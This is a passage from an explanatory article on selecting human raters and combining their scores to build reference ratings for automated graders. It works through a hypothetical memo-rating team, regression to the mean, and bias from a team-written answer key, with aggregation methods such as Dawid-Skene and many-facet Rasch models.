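Ricker-Pedley also tried failing anyone who gave a score far from the correct one. Results under this rule correlated better with later exact agreement, but short tests classified raters much less accurately under it. This may be because large misses are rare. A rater who makes one on 3% of essays has a 74% chance of making none in ten essays, but only a 10% chance of making none in 75.

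Palermo's study is much larger and uses live scoring. Its 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to pre-scored responses hidden among the work of students in grades 3 to 11. On the scale from 0 to 2, raters differed from the expert scores by 0.15 points on average, equivalent to roughly a one-point error on one in seven responses.

Raters with better qualification scores were only slightly more accurate later. Scoring ten percentage points higher on the qualification sets was associated with an average error at most about 0.01 points lower. Raters who missed by two points on one qualification set but passed on another had an average error 0.02 points higher than otherwise similar raters, equivalent to about two more one-point errors per hundred responses. Scoring experience, education and current work as a teacher did not predict accuracy.

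These small effects probably understate the value of testing, since the study left out everyone who failed. Statisticians call this restriction of range. When a sample contains only people above a cutoff, their test scores vary less and so predict less. ETS suggests running a special study in which people who fail the qualifying test also score under normal conditions. The memo team could pay a few people who failed the test to score the same memos as the panel, keep their ratings out of the reference scores, and see whether they do worse than the panel.

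In Palermo's data, differences between raters accounted for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 22% for differences between responses. He concludes that companies would gain more from improving how raters score difficult responses than from selecting raters more carefully. But he thinks training, qualification and monitoring probably explain why the raters differed so little. A team that recruits from a broader pool and trains people less may find larger differences between raters, and so gain more from a qualification test.

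In classroom observation, raters who pass a certification test can still make large errors. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* analyses data from the Measures of Effective Teaching project, in which current and former teachers scored videos of lessons. Between 56% and 83% of candidates passed certification within two attempts, depending on the rubric. Those who went on to score lessons had average errors about as large as the standard deviation of the lessons' scores, or larger. An error of that size could move a lesson from the 50th percentile to the 16th or the 84th.

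Differences between raters explained less than 10% of the variation in the size of these errors. For most of the rubrics and data sets, over half of that variation did not recur when the same rater scored the same video again. Certification in this field often uses four or five videos, which is too few to tell which raters are worse. The study also suggests that removing individual raters might not improve the scores much. A team in this position might do better to spend its money on a clearer rubric or more raters per item.

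Some evidence suggests that repeated testing keeps bad scores out. Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, followed new essay raters over time. An additional training session raised accuracy by about 6% on the calibration essays, which raters must pass before scoring. The gain was smaller on the essays used to monitor live scoring, and Choi and Wolfe found that screening by the calibration test could explain the difference. Raters who were scoring poorly that day had presumably failed the test and so never scored live essays, which left less for the training to improve.

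Choi and Wolfe also found that new raters became more accurate with experience, on average. This seems to conflict with Palermo's finding that experience made no difference. But Palermo compared people who had worked on fewer than four scoring projects with people who had worked on more, so he could have missed improvement early in a rater's first project.

### Why accuracy falls after selection

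People who pass a test will, on average, do worse on the next one even if their ability hasn't changed. This is regression to the mean. Some of those who passed were good and some were lucky, and the luck won't carry over. If candidates' true accuracies follow a typical bell-like distribution, the best estimate of someone's later accuracy is roughly

pool average + reliability × (test score − pool average)

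Candidates in the memo team's pool average 70%, and the test's reliability is 0.50. A candidate who gets 18 of 20 right scores 90%, which is 20 points above the average. Her expected accuracy on new memos is 70 + 0.50 × 20, or 80%.

The same calculation for the whole pool gives the following results:

| | Average on the test | Expected average on new memos |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates who pass (59%) | 80% | 75% |
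| Candidates who fail (41%) | 56% | 63% |

Selection raised the panel's true accuracy from 70% to 75%. But the test scores make the improvement look twice as large, and about a quarter of the people who passed have a true accuracy below 70%. With a 100-memo test, the passing group's scores would overstate its accuracy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

The test helps less when candidates are closer in accuracy. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10, the 20-memo test would raise the panel's accuracy by only about 1.5 points. Those who passed would still average about 78% on the test.

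A team that doesn't expect regression to the mean may suspect fatigue or drift when accuracy falls from 80% to 75% in the first week. If it retrains everyone who failed and their average rises from 56% to 63%, it may credit the training, although they would have improved that much on a second test without it. To check whether retraining works, the team needs a comparison group that takes the second test without being retrained.

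The team shouldn't report the qualification scores as the accuracy of its panel. To measure accuracy, it should give the chosen raters a new set of pre-scored memos and not use the results to decide whom to keep. If it also drops the worst raters on the new set, those scores will have the same bias.

### Credentials, keys, peers and self-consistency

The team could choose raters in other ways, or combine several:

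| Basis for choosing | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Easy to check, and some memos require subject knowledge | Says little about how well someone applies a rubric |
| Agreement with a key | Can catch misunderstanding, severity and carelessness | Only as good as the key |
| Agreement with other raters | Doesn't require a key | Can reject a good rater whom the others outnumber |
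| Self-consistency | Requires neither a key nor other raters | Someone who gives every memo a 6 is perfectly consistent |

Credentials have been a poor predictor of accuracy in essay scoring. Powers and colleagues found that, after training, many inexperienced readers were as accurate as experienced ones. *Qualifying Readers for the Online Scoring Network* (Powers, Kubota and colleagues, 1998) describes a smaller second study, in which people without the credentials then required could also learn to score accurately. This study is closer to the memo team's task because its essays analyse an argument.

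Palermo's results don't show that anyone could rate the memos, because his raters all had four-year degrees and had passed an interview. He also cites an experiment with a biology exam in which the relation between raters' education and accuracy differed for answers that took more complex thinking to evaluate. A research memo may contain an error that only a specialist would notice, and training on the rubric wouldn't make up for a lack of specialist knowledge.

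Training raters toward a common key may also hide the effects of their different backgrounds. In SummEval, for instance, the experts' average scores were almost unrelated to the crowdworkers', though the two groups' procedures also differed. Background may therefore matter more than it did in Palermo's data when AI projects hire raters for their expertise and give them little training.

If a team has no key and selects raters by how well they agree with one another, it can select for a shared error. Suppose that all but one of the raters reward fluent prose, as in the earlier example where soundness accounted for 3.00 points of variance between memos and prose for 1.00. The remaining rater makes just as many random errors but ignores style. Her ratings have a correlation of 0.76 with soundness, compared with 0.69 for each of the others. But the others correlate with one another at 0.64 and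 with her at only 0.52, so a team that dropped the rater with the lowest agreement would drop the one who judges soundness best.

Self-consistency is most useful alongside a key. The team could put a few memos into the test twice, far enough apart that candidates are unlikely to remember their first scores. If a candidate disagrees with both the key and her own earlier scores, she is probably careless or unsure how to use the scale. If she disagrees with the key but repeats her scores, she may have misunderstood the rubric or have a different view of what makes an argument sound. The team should ask for her reasons before rejecting her.

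For the memo team, a sensible order would be to first require enough subject knowledge to follow the memos, then train everyone on scored examples, and then test each rater's agreement with a key. A rater's low agreement with the others would be a reason to look more closely at her scores, but not to fail her automatically.

However, the evidence for testing raters against a key is somewhat circular. Ricker-Pedley measured later accuracy against vetted scores like those in the qualification test, and Palermo measured it against expert scores from the same assessment program. If the experts had favoured fluent prose, candidates who learned to favour it would have passed the test and then looked accurate on the hidden responses too. Testing whether the people who pass are better judges of soundness would require a comparison with something outside the key. For example, independent specialists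 could check the arguments in memos these raters scored highly for serious mistakes.

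## Selection bias when the team writes the screening tasks

Even a long, well-designed qualification test has a problem if the team that wants the ratings also writes the key. The memo team's project might go like this:

1. The team picks 20 memos for its test and agrees on a score for each.
2. It hires the candidates whose scores match that key.
3. The new raters score a few hundred memos and agree closely with each other.
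4. The team adjusts a language model until its scores match the raters' scores.
5. It reports that its grader matches human judgment.

None of these steps checks the scores against anything outside the team's own judgment. If the team overvalues fluent prose, it will tend to hire raters who do too, and they will agree with each other partly because they share that preference. The grader will learn the preference from their ratings, and in the final comparison the team will count it as accuracy.

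*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) warns about part of this circularity, calling it "perilous" to evaluate a model using the same people whose ratings trained it. Good results would show that the model had fitted those people's judgments, but not that the judgments captured what the researchers cared about.

### A model of the shared viewpoint

Suppose that T is a memo's soundness, B is whatever the team's viewpoint adds to or subtracts from its score, and E is a rater's random error. Each has a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. Some candidates share the team's viewpoint and others don't:

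answer key = T + B

rating from someone who shares the viewpoint = T + B + E

rating from someone who doesn't = T + E

A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The first kind of rater has both T and B in common with the key, so the covariance is 2. Her ratings have a variance of 3 and the key has a variance of 2, which gives a correlation of 2 / √6, or 0.82. The other kind has only T in common with the key, and her correlation is 1 / √4, or 0.50. The remaining figures follow in the same way:

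| Correlation | Raters who share the viewpoint | Raters who don't |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with the key | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Two raters with each other | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| One rater with soundness | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Mean of five raters with soundness | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Screening keeps the people in the first column, who do better on both statistics the team can calculate and worse on the two it can't. Averaging widens the gap because it removes random error but not the shared viewpoint.

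Even a short test separates the two groups well. If the team requires a correlation of at least 0.7 with the key on 20 memos, about 87% of the candidates who share its viewpoint will pass, compared with about 10% of the others. So if only a quarter of the candidates share the viewpoint, they will still make up three-quarters of the panel. A 100-memo test would pass nearly all of the first group and about one in a thousand of the second. A longer test is more reliable, but if the key is biased, it also makes the panel more uniform.

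The team could then choose the wrong grader. A grader that has perfectly learned T + B would have a correlation of 0.95 with the mean of five screened raters, while one that perfectly measures soundness would have a correlation of only 0.67.

The rejected candidates still make the better panel if, unlike in the model so far, they have biases of their own. If each has a personal viewpoint, also with a variance of 1 and unrelated to anyone else's, a rejected candidate is no better than a hired one, since both correlate with soundness at 0.58. Two rejected candidates correlate with each other at only 0.33. But the mean of five rejected candidates' ratings correlates with soundness at 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the screened panel, because their different biases partly cancel out.

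A better objection is that B may be small and the rejected candidates careless. If B has a variance of only 0.1 and the rejected candidates have an error variance of 3, screening is worth doing, because the mean of five screened raters correlates with soundness at 0.88 and the mean of five rejected ones at 0.79. The overall effect of screening depends on how much carelessness it removes and how much shared bias it adds, but agreement between the hired raters goes up whether or not screening helps.

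### How OpenAI screened its raters

Two OpenAI projects documented this kind of screening unusually well. One was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), which trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. This time the researchers defined the goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the lowest performers.

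On one set of comparisons, raters chose the same summary as the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which is about the same given the margins of error, so the raters were good substitutes for the researchers, as the project intended. But when researchers had discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. An answer key that a team settles by discussion can therefore suggest much more agreement than there was in the members' separate judgments.

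Agreement with the researchers also affected the choice of automated grader, a reward model that predicts which of two summaries people will prefer. For each rater, Stiennon and his co-authors found a level of stated confidence above which they expected the rater's choices to match their own 80% of the time. They used only choices above that level to select the best reward model, which gave less weight to comparisons on which raters and researchers were likely to differ.

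Stricter selection didn't seem to help much, though. Excluding ratings from people with poorer agreement did not make the reward model more accurate. Those people had already passed the initial screening, so the result is only weak evidence about the value of having a test at all.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 raters for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for roughly 75% agreement. They also wanted a team that could recognise what different groups would find offensive. Since they could not legally hire by demographic group, they asked candidates which topics and cultures they felt able to judge.

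The project then hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The model above predicts the opposite. The unscreened raters may have shared some other viewpoint or seen easier comparisons, or the screened raters may have noticed subtler problems that people disagree about. Screening raters for agreement with a team doesn't always make them agree more with each other.

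The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, which is good evidence that the screening didn't produce the main result. However, the raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons, so a change of raters that would reverse a closer result might not reverse this one.

Another experiment in the same paper is less informative about screening. Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters who had supplied training data into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters in the training groups and 69.6% for the group left out. This shows that the reward models worked for new raters from the screened pool, but it doesn't show whether they would work for people who had failed the screening test.

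Later projects have used similar methods. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models, describes a test that required candidates to match team members' preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. For *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a paper on making automated graders agree with people, the researchers wrote ten test examples from their own guidelines and admitted 21 people who scored above 80%. The *PLLuM* project (2025), which built a family of Polish language models, had candidates rate 100 samples that experts had already scored and kept those who agreed with the experts often enough. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training with human feedback, calls agreement with experts a standard screening criterion.

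### High agreement without demonstrated accuracy

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, looked for crowdworkers who would agree with each other about summaries. They gave 200 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a short test, with the researchers' own ratings as the answer key. Only 26 workers passed, with at most one mistake per quality rated, and 12 of those completed a longer trial.

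Eight of the 12 then finished a new task, scoring how much information two summaries had in common. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who had not gone through the selection. Much of this improvement probably came from removing careless people, since 62 of the original 200 had failed a simple attention check.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the selected workers with experts on 50 questions. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65. An interval this wide is what one would expect from about ten independent items, and it includes fairly strong correlations, so the result doesn't show that the workers were wrong. But the study had shown high agreement among the workers without showing that they were accurate, and the researchers acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee correctness.

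The researchers recruited a second panel through CloudResearch, a commercial service. Its internal agreement was nearly the same as the first panel's, and the two panels' scores correlated significantly with each other. But the second panel's correlation with the experts was only 0.08, with a similarly wide interval. Agreement between two crowd panels is therefore not enough to show that either would agree with experts.

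*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared groups of people who had chosen the better of two AI answers. In the comparison close to the memo team's situation, one group was the researchers who created the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, and the other was experts they recruited. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the groups gave different verdicts 30.5% of the time, counting ties, and picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. In the MultiPref data set, experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 items where each group was unanimous.

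Some of these reversals would happen by chance. MultiPref had two raters from each group per item. Suppose every rater independently picked the better answer 80% of the time and nobody declared a tie. If two pairs from the same group were each unanimous, they would still pick opposite winners about 11% of the time. We therefore can't tell from Jha's percentages how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the groups. That would require comparing disagreement between groups with disagreement within them.

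Switching groups did not change the ranking of the six AI models in either data set. But Jha estimates that it would change the position of at least one model in 28% of rankings of six models and 86% of rankings of ten, because models in a longer ranking are closer together. A biased panel is less of a problem for a team that only wants to tell a good system from a bad one than for a team that needs accurate scores for individual memos.

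### What the test leaves out

Screening tasks may cover only part of the real work. Three of the four criteria for hiring InstructGPT's raters concerned sensitive content, but only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained any. The emphasis was reasonable because mistakes about sensitive content can do more harm, but skill at spotting an offensive reply is weak evidence of skill at judging a short story. The memo team would have the same problem if every bad memo in its test contained a logical fallacy, while most bad memos in its real work left out contrary evidence.

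A team may also choose test items that are too clear-cut. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, required candidates to judge nine of ten easily distinguished pairs of answers correctly. Two candidates who are each right on 97% of easy pairs would each have about a 97% chance of passing, even if one decides close cases by substance and the other by style. The test is useful for catching careless people without filtering by viewpoint, but it provides no evidence that those who pass will agree on harder items.

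Teams understandably use easy items because they can agree on the key. Stiennon and colleagues agreed among themselves on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and 65% of the hardest. If a team throws out the items it argues about, it removes the ones that would have shown where its judgment is uncertain. Automated graders also do better on easy items. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), which studied four data sets and three language models, reports that the best predictor of a model's agreement with people was how much the people agreed with each other. If the memo team checks a grader only on clear-cut memos, it will overestimate how well the grader performs.

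Screening can also change the makeup of the panel. Eckman and colleagues explain that selection bias arises when people's likelihood of taking part is related to the labels they give. They cite studies in which conservative raters were less likely to flag anti-Black language, and raters in the United States were more likely than raters in India to see a bird in an ambiguous image. People who sign up for rating work are already an unusual group, and a qualification test selects among them again.

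The risk is greater when the test measures values. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark about social norms, describes screening 350 people partly on whether they could identify the best action in a scene. A third passed, and 58% of the benchmark's raters were White. Without the racial makeup of those who failed, we can't tell whether the test changed the mix. *D2VBench* (2026), which presents value dilemmas, describes choosing raters who had no obvious value biases and whose kappa with a gold standard was above 0.75. Someone who understood the dilemmas but ranked the values differently could fail.

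Recruiting a more varied panel may not be enough. In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023) asked 98 people, balanced by sex and across seven ethnic groups, to judge strangers' income, warmth and competence from photographs. The raters' ethnicity affected their answers, so losing an ethnic group from the panel could change the labels. But the raters also held stereotypes that didn't depend on their own background, and a varied panel would still share those.

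Filtering raters by their agreement with each other can worsen the loss of raters who disagree. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) tested three filtering methods on two data sets in which earlier researchers had identified 15% and 19% of raters as giving careless or dishonest answers. Yet once a filter removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels drifted away from those of the genuine raters, because the filters were removing people who disagreed.

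Most of the bad raters looked like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, which can agree quite well with a panel if that answer is common. *NUTMEG* (2025) points out that when two groups of good raters disagree systematically, a statistical model that estimates each rater's competence may lead a team to conclude that its raters are bad.

### When matching the team is the goal

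Sometimes the team's viewpoint belongs in the scores. If a company wants to know whether its chatbot follows the company's own policy, a rater who applies a policy she likes better is making a mistake. In the model, the construct is then T + B. The mean rating from five screened raters correlates with T + B at 0.95, while the mean from five raters who don't share the viewpoint correlates at only 0.65. The ratings are the same whether B is a bias or part of what the team wants to measure, so the team has to decide which it is on other grounds.

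*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to collect labels. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own opinions, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief set out in the guidelines. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends the prescriptive approach for content moderation. For example, if a system should remove only explicit hate, labels based on a broader definition of hate would train it to remove posts it should keep.

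This is a good defence of team-written screening, but it covers fewer cases than it may seem to. A policy that bars a chatbot from stating drug doses settles most cases by itself. But if the policy bars harmful medical advice, the company can't simply decide which advice is harmful. It needs doctors for that, and an answer key written by its policy staff may be wrong.

The key may also contain unwritten preferences. To check, the team could give capable outsiders the policy, without its key or its training, and see whether they reach the key's scores. If they don't, the policy is unclear or the key reflects something the policy doesn't state. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline supports each label, which would help distinguish the two problems. If outsiders cite the right rule but apply it differently, the rule's wording is probably unclear. If no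 rule supports the key's score, the score reflects the team's own preference.

The defence also depends on what the team reports. A screened panel may support the conclusion that "our grader applies our policy as our staff would". "Our grader agrees with humans" is a much broader claim, and "our grader recognises sound arguments" is a claim about soundness, which doesn't depend on the team's definition. The memo team can choose a rubric for soundness, but the rubric is wrong if it gives high scores to memos with serious errors of reasoning.

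### Ways out of the circle

The team could ask outsiders to choose half of the test memos and write the key for that half. Suppose the outsiders have their own viewpoint, as strong as the team's but unrelated to it. The ratings of candidates who share the team's viewpoint would then correlate at 0.82 with the team's half of the key and 0.41 with the outsiders' half, averaging 0.61. Candidates with neither viewpoint would average 0.50. The advantage of sharing the team's viewpoint would therefore fall to 0.11, from 0.32 when the team writes the whole key.

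The outsiders will need to be paid, and they will need to learn the rubric, or their key will differ from the team's simply because they don't know it. They also have to be real outsiders, since former colleagues from the same field might share the team's viewpoint. A cheaper option is to let candidates challenge the key. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of Russian-language models, required candidates to reach a matching score of 0.7, but also had a supervisor read their comments where they differed from the reference answers. This could reveal a mistake in the key, although the supervisor still decides who is right.

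InstructGPT used unscreened raters as a comparison panel. The memo team could do something similar by hiring people who had passed only an attention check and a test of basic knowledge, and having them score some of the same memos as the main panel. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) provides a statistic for comparing two panels, called cross-kappa. It works like Krippendorff's alpha, except that each pair contains one rating from each panel. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) notes that if one panel perfectly replicates the other, agreement between the panels will equal agreement within each.

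The same comparison works with correlations. In the model, two raters' scores correlate at 0.67 within the screened panel and 0.50 within the other, but at 0.41 across panels. If the panels differed only in random error, the correlation across panels would be about √(0.67 × 0.50), or 0.58. Jha's percentages lack this baseline. Dividing 0.41 by 0.58 gives 0.71, an estimate of the correlation between the two panels' true scores.

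With the comparison panel, the team would also choose the other grader. The mean rating from five of its raters correlates at 0.91 with the grader that measures soundness and 0.65 with the one that learned the team's viewpoint. In practice the team wouldn't know which panel was right, but it would know that its result depends on the panel, and it could read the memos on which the panels differ most.

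With 60 memos, three comparison raters per memo and 15 minutes per rating, this would take 45 hours. If the true figure were 0.71 and the main panel also had three raters per memo, the 95% interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.90. That is enough to show that the panels differ, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

A comparison panel can share the main panel's errors, so the team should also look for evidence that doesn't come from anyone's overall impression of a memo. It could check whether forecasts in the memos came true, or whether later investigation upheld their main claims. Such evidence is slow to arrive and only loosely related to soundness, since a memo's conclusion can be false even when its argument is good, or true even when its argument is bad.

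Comparing panels by outcomes therefore takes many memos. If an outcome correlates at 0.5 with soundness, the mean of five screened raters would correlate with that outcome at 0.34, and the mean of five raters without the viewpoint would correlate with it at 0.46. The team would need about 350 memos with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Planting serious errors in otherwise good memos would give faster results, but only for errors the team had thought of.

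Instead of requiring a close match with its key, the team could reject raters who contradict themselves when they score the same memo twice. But if it measures consistency by correlation, the cutoff would still favour people who share the team's viewpoint, because a stable bias makes a rater's scores more repeatable. In the model, a rater's two sets of scores correlate at 0.67 if she shares the viewpoint and 0.50 if she doesn't.

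Both groups' first and second scores typically differ by the same number of points, so a limit on that difference wouldn't favour either group. The team could catch anyone who gives every memo a 6 by including a few clearly good and clearly bad memos. But to find consistent raters who had misunderstood the rubric, the team would have to ask raters for their reasons, which takes longer than comparing scores.

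Readers need to know the screening test and its pass rate to judge the effect of screening. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from research papers on language technology. The papers reported how people were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and released guidelines for 34.1%. They generally gave less detail when people evaluated models than when people built data sets. Large AI companies have also become less open. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found a full account of rater selection for InstructGPT but no further information for GPT-4 and later work.

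*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, comes closer to what readers need. It describes the test items and pass marks and reports that 24 of 33 crowdworkers passed. A pass rate alone is ambiguous, because a low one could result from careless applicants, a hard test or an unusual answer key. The memo team could make its own pass rate more useful by also releasing the key, the reasons for each score and the anonymous scores of everyone who failed. Because future candidates could look up the answers, the team should publish a version of the test that it no longer uses.

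## Combining several ratings into one reference score

After screening its raters, the memo team collects three scores for each memo and needs one reference score to compare with the grader's. Suppose a memo gets 7, 7 and 1. The mean is 5 and the median is 7. If the third rater misread the scale, 7 is the better reference score. If she noticed a flaw that the others missed, such as an argument that assumes its own conclusion, her 1 may be the most accurate of the three. The team can't tell from the scores alone which happened, so every method of combining them relies on assumptions about the raters.

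### Averages, votes and experts

Using the mean relies on the raters' errors being independent and roughly cancelling out. The mean uses every score, so one careless rater can move it a long way. The median is less affected by such a rater, but it is less precise when all the raters are careful. With three raters whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is 0.87 points for the mean and 1.00 for the median. The team could use the mean and reread any memo whose mean and median are far apart.

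A majority vote suits categories such as pass and fail. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes that voting works only if there are few enough labels for some raters to choose the same one. On a scale from 0 to 10, three raters will often give three different scores. Voting also treats all raters as equally expert. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, by Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, says this assumption has repeatedly been shown to be false.

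A team can instead collect two ratings and have an expert settle the disagreements. This assumes that the expert is right and that two raters who agree are right. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, note that two raters who are each 80% accurate on a two-way choice will both be wrong on 4% of items. They will disagree on another 32%. If the expert decides 95% of those correctly, 5.6% of the final labels will be wrong, and most of these errors will be on items the expert never saw.

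Real raters may do worse, because a hard item can mislead both. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which people marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. The memo team's expert should therefore also score a random sample of the memos on which the raters agreed, and she shouldn't see their scores first. If she belongs to the team, her decisions may bring the team's viewpoint into the reference scores even when the raters don't share it.

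Discussion lets raters correct each other's misreadings. The person who gave the memo a 1 can point to the circular step, and the others can check whether it is there. Discussion fails when raters yield to whoever is most confident. If the final score gives one rater a weight of 60% and the other two 20% each, it is only as precise as the mean of 2.3 independent ratings. The raters will also seem to agree perfectly, as OpenAI's researchers nearly did after discussing their comparisons of summaries. The team should record separate scores first, discuss only the memos with large gaps, and have each rater revise her score privately. If the revisions usually move toward the same person's scores, she is effectively setting the reference scores alone.

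### Estimating each rater's error rates

The team could give better raters more weight, but without an answer key it doesn't know who they are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records, where nobody knew the patient's "true" response. Their model assumes that each item belongs to one true category, that each rater has her own error rates for each category, and that raters make their errors independently. For memos that are either good or bad, a computer can estimate the model like this:

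1. Guess which memos are bad, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how often each rater fails bad memos and how often she fails good ones.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each memo is bad.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each memo as partly good and partly bad according to its probability, until the results stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes's rule. The probability that a memo is bad is proportional to the share of bad memos multiplied by each rater's probability of giving a bad memo the label she gave. Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example with three raters. In terms of memos, two raters fail a memo and the third passes it:

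| | If the memo is bad | If the memo is good |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all memos | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that the first rater fails it | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that the second rater fails it | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the third rater passes it | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

The probability that the memo is bad is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 0.11, although most raters failed it. The first two raters fail many good memos, so their votes are weak evidence. Bad memos are also rare. If half of all memos were bad, the probability would be 0.34.

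The model can also learn from biased raters. A rater who fails too many memos may still fail bad ones more often than good ones, and the model uses that difference. If she fails 90% of the good memos and 90% of the bad ones, her label has no effect on the result.

Paun and colleagues tested the Dawid-Skene model and five others on four data sets with known answers. Dawid-Skene had its largest advantage over majority vote on labels from an online game, where it was 94% accurate and majority vote was 88% accurate. A few skilled players had supplied most of those labels, and many weaker players the rest. Dawid-Skene also beat majority vote on another data set, by 92% to 90%, but offered no real advantage on the remaining two. In one of those, nearly all the raters were more than 95% accurate, so there was little to gain from weighting them. *AGORA* (2026) describes a similar pattern for panels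 of automated graders, using a different model designed for ordered scores. That model's advantage over the mean grew as the graders' reliability varied more.

The memo team would have trouble using Dawid-Skene on its full 11-point scale. The model would have 110 error rates for each rater, far too many to estimate from the 30 memos each rater scored in the pilot. Paun and colleagues found that even with fewer categories, the model could fit a small data set too closely and then predict new labels poorly. Versions that pull each rater's estimates toward the group's average usually avoided this problem. The team could also reduce its scores to pass and fail if that is the only decision it needs to make.

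*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) gives one case where Dawid-Skene is much better than majority vote and one where it is worse. If most raters guess and a few are experts, the guesses can outweigh the experts' ratings in a majority vote, while Dawid-Skene identifies the experts and relies on their ratings. Dawid-Skene is worse when half the raters know economics, the other half know biology, and nearly all the memos are about economics. It then gives the economists most of the weight even on the few biology memos, where they are guessing, while a majority vote counts the biologists equally.

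The larger problem is that the model scores raters by how well they agree with their peers, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* calls "a popularity contest for labels". Like screening by peer agreement, this can penalise a good rater who disagrees with the majority.

### Correcting for severity

A different model keeps the numerical scale and focuses on how strict each rater is. Suppose comparisons on shared memos show that Rater A scores 1 point higher than the panel's average and Rater C scores 1 point lower, while Rater B is average. The team can add or subtract those amounts:

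| | Original scores | Mean | Corrected scores | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First memo | A gives 7, B gives 6 | 6.5 | 6 and 6 | 6.0 |
| Second memo | B gives 7, C gives 5 | 6.0 | 7 and 6 | 6.5 |

The first memo looked better only because a lenient rater had scored it.

Adding points breaks down near the ends of the scale. A strict rater can't take 2 points off a memo that would otherwise get a 1, so severity has less effect there. The many-facet Rasch model handles this by working with log-odds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write it in this form:

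log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = quality − difficulty − severity − step k

The left side compares the chance of score k with the chance of the score just below it. Quality belongs to the memo, difficulty to the criterion (it may be harder to score well on evidence than on clarity), and severity to the rater. The last term is the extra difficulty of moving up to score k. In their version this term varies by rater, so the model can also represent someone who avoids the ends of the scale.

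With only pass and fail, one criterion and the step set to zero, the equation becomes log-odds of a pass = quality − severity. Suppose a rater with a severity of 1 has a 50% chance of passing a memo. Her log-odds are 0, so the memo's quality is 1. A rater of average severity (0) would pass it 73% of the time. If the strict rater's chance were 88%, her log-odds would be 2 and the memo's quality 3, and the average rater would pass it 95% of the time. The same severity therefore lowers the chance of a pass by 23 percentage points near the middle of the probability scale, but by only 7 near the top.

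The team can convert the results back to its own scale by calculating the score an average rater would be expected to give each memo. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, call this a fair average and used such scores as the standard for testing language models on 140 essays by learners of English. They began with 80 raters and kept the 12 whose scores fitted the rating model acceptably on every quality. This raised Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality from 0.30 to 0.58. The increase doesn't show that the 12 were better judges, because fitting the rating model partly means agreeing with the rest of the panel.

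Every rater in that study scored every essay, so correcting for severity would barely change the essays' order. The correction matters most when different people score different items. The raters must then have some items in common, as they did in the memo team's pilot, or no model can separate the raters' strictness from the quality of the memos.

A small overlap between raters may not be enough to correct for differences in their severity. With the pilot's 12 shared memos per pair and its variance estimates, the estimated gap in severity between two raters has a standard error of about 0.4 points, while typical gaps are around 1 point. Suppose the six raters instead formed a chain, in which the first shared 12 memos with the second, the second shared 12 others with the third, and so on. Errors would build up at each link, and the estimated gap between the first and last raters would have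 a standard error of 1.2 points. Adjusting scores with such an imprecise estimate could make them worse.

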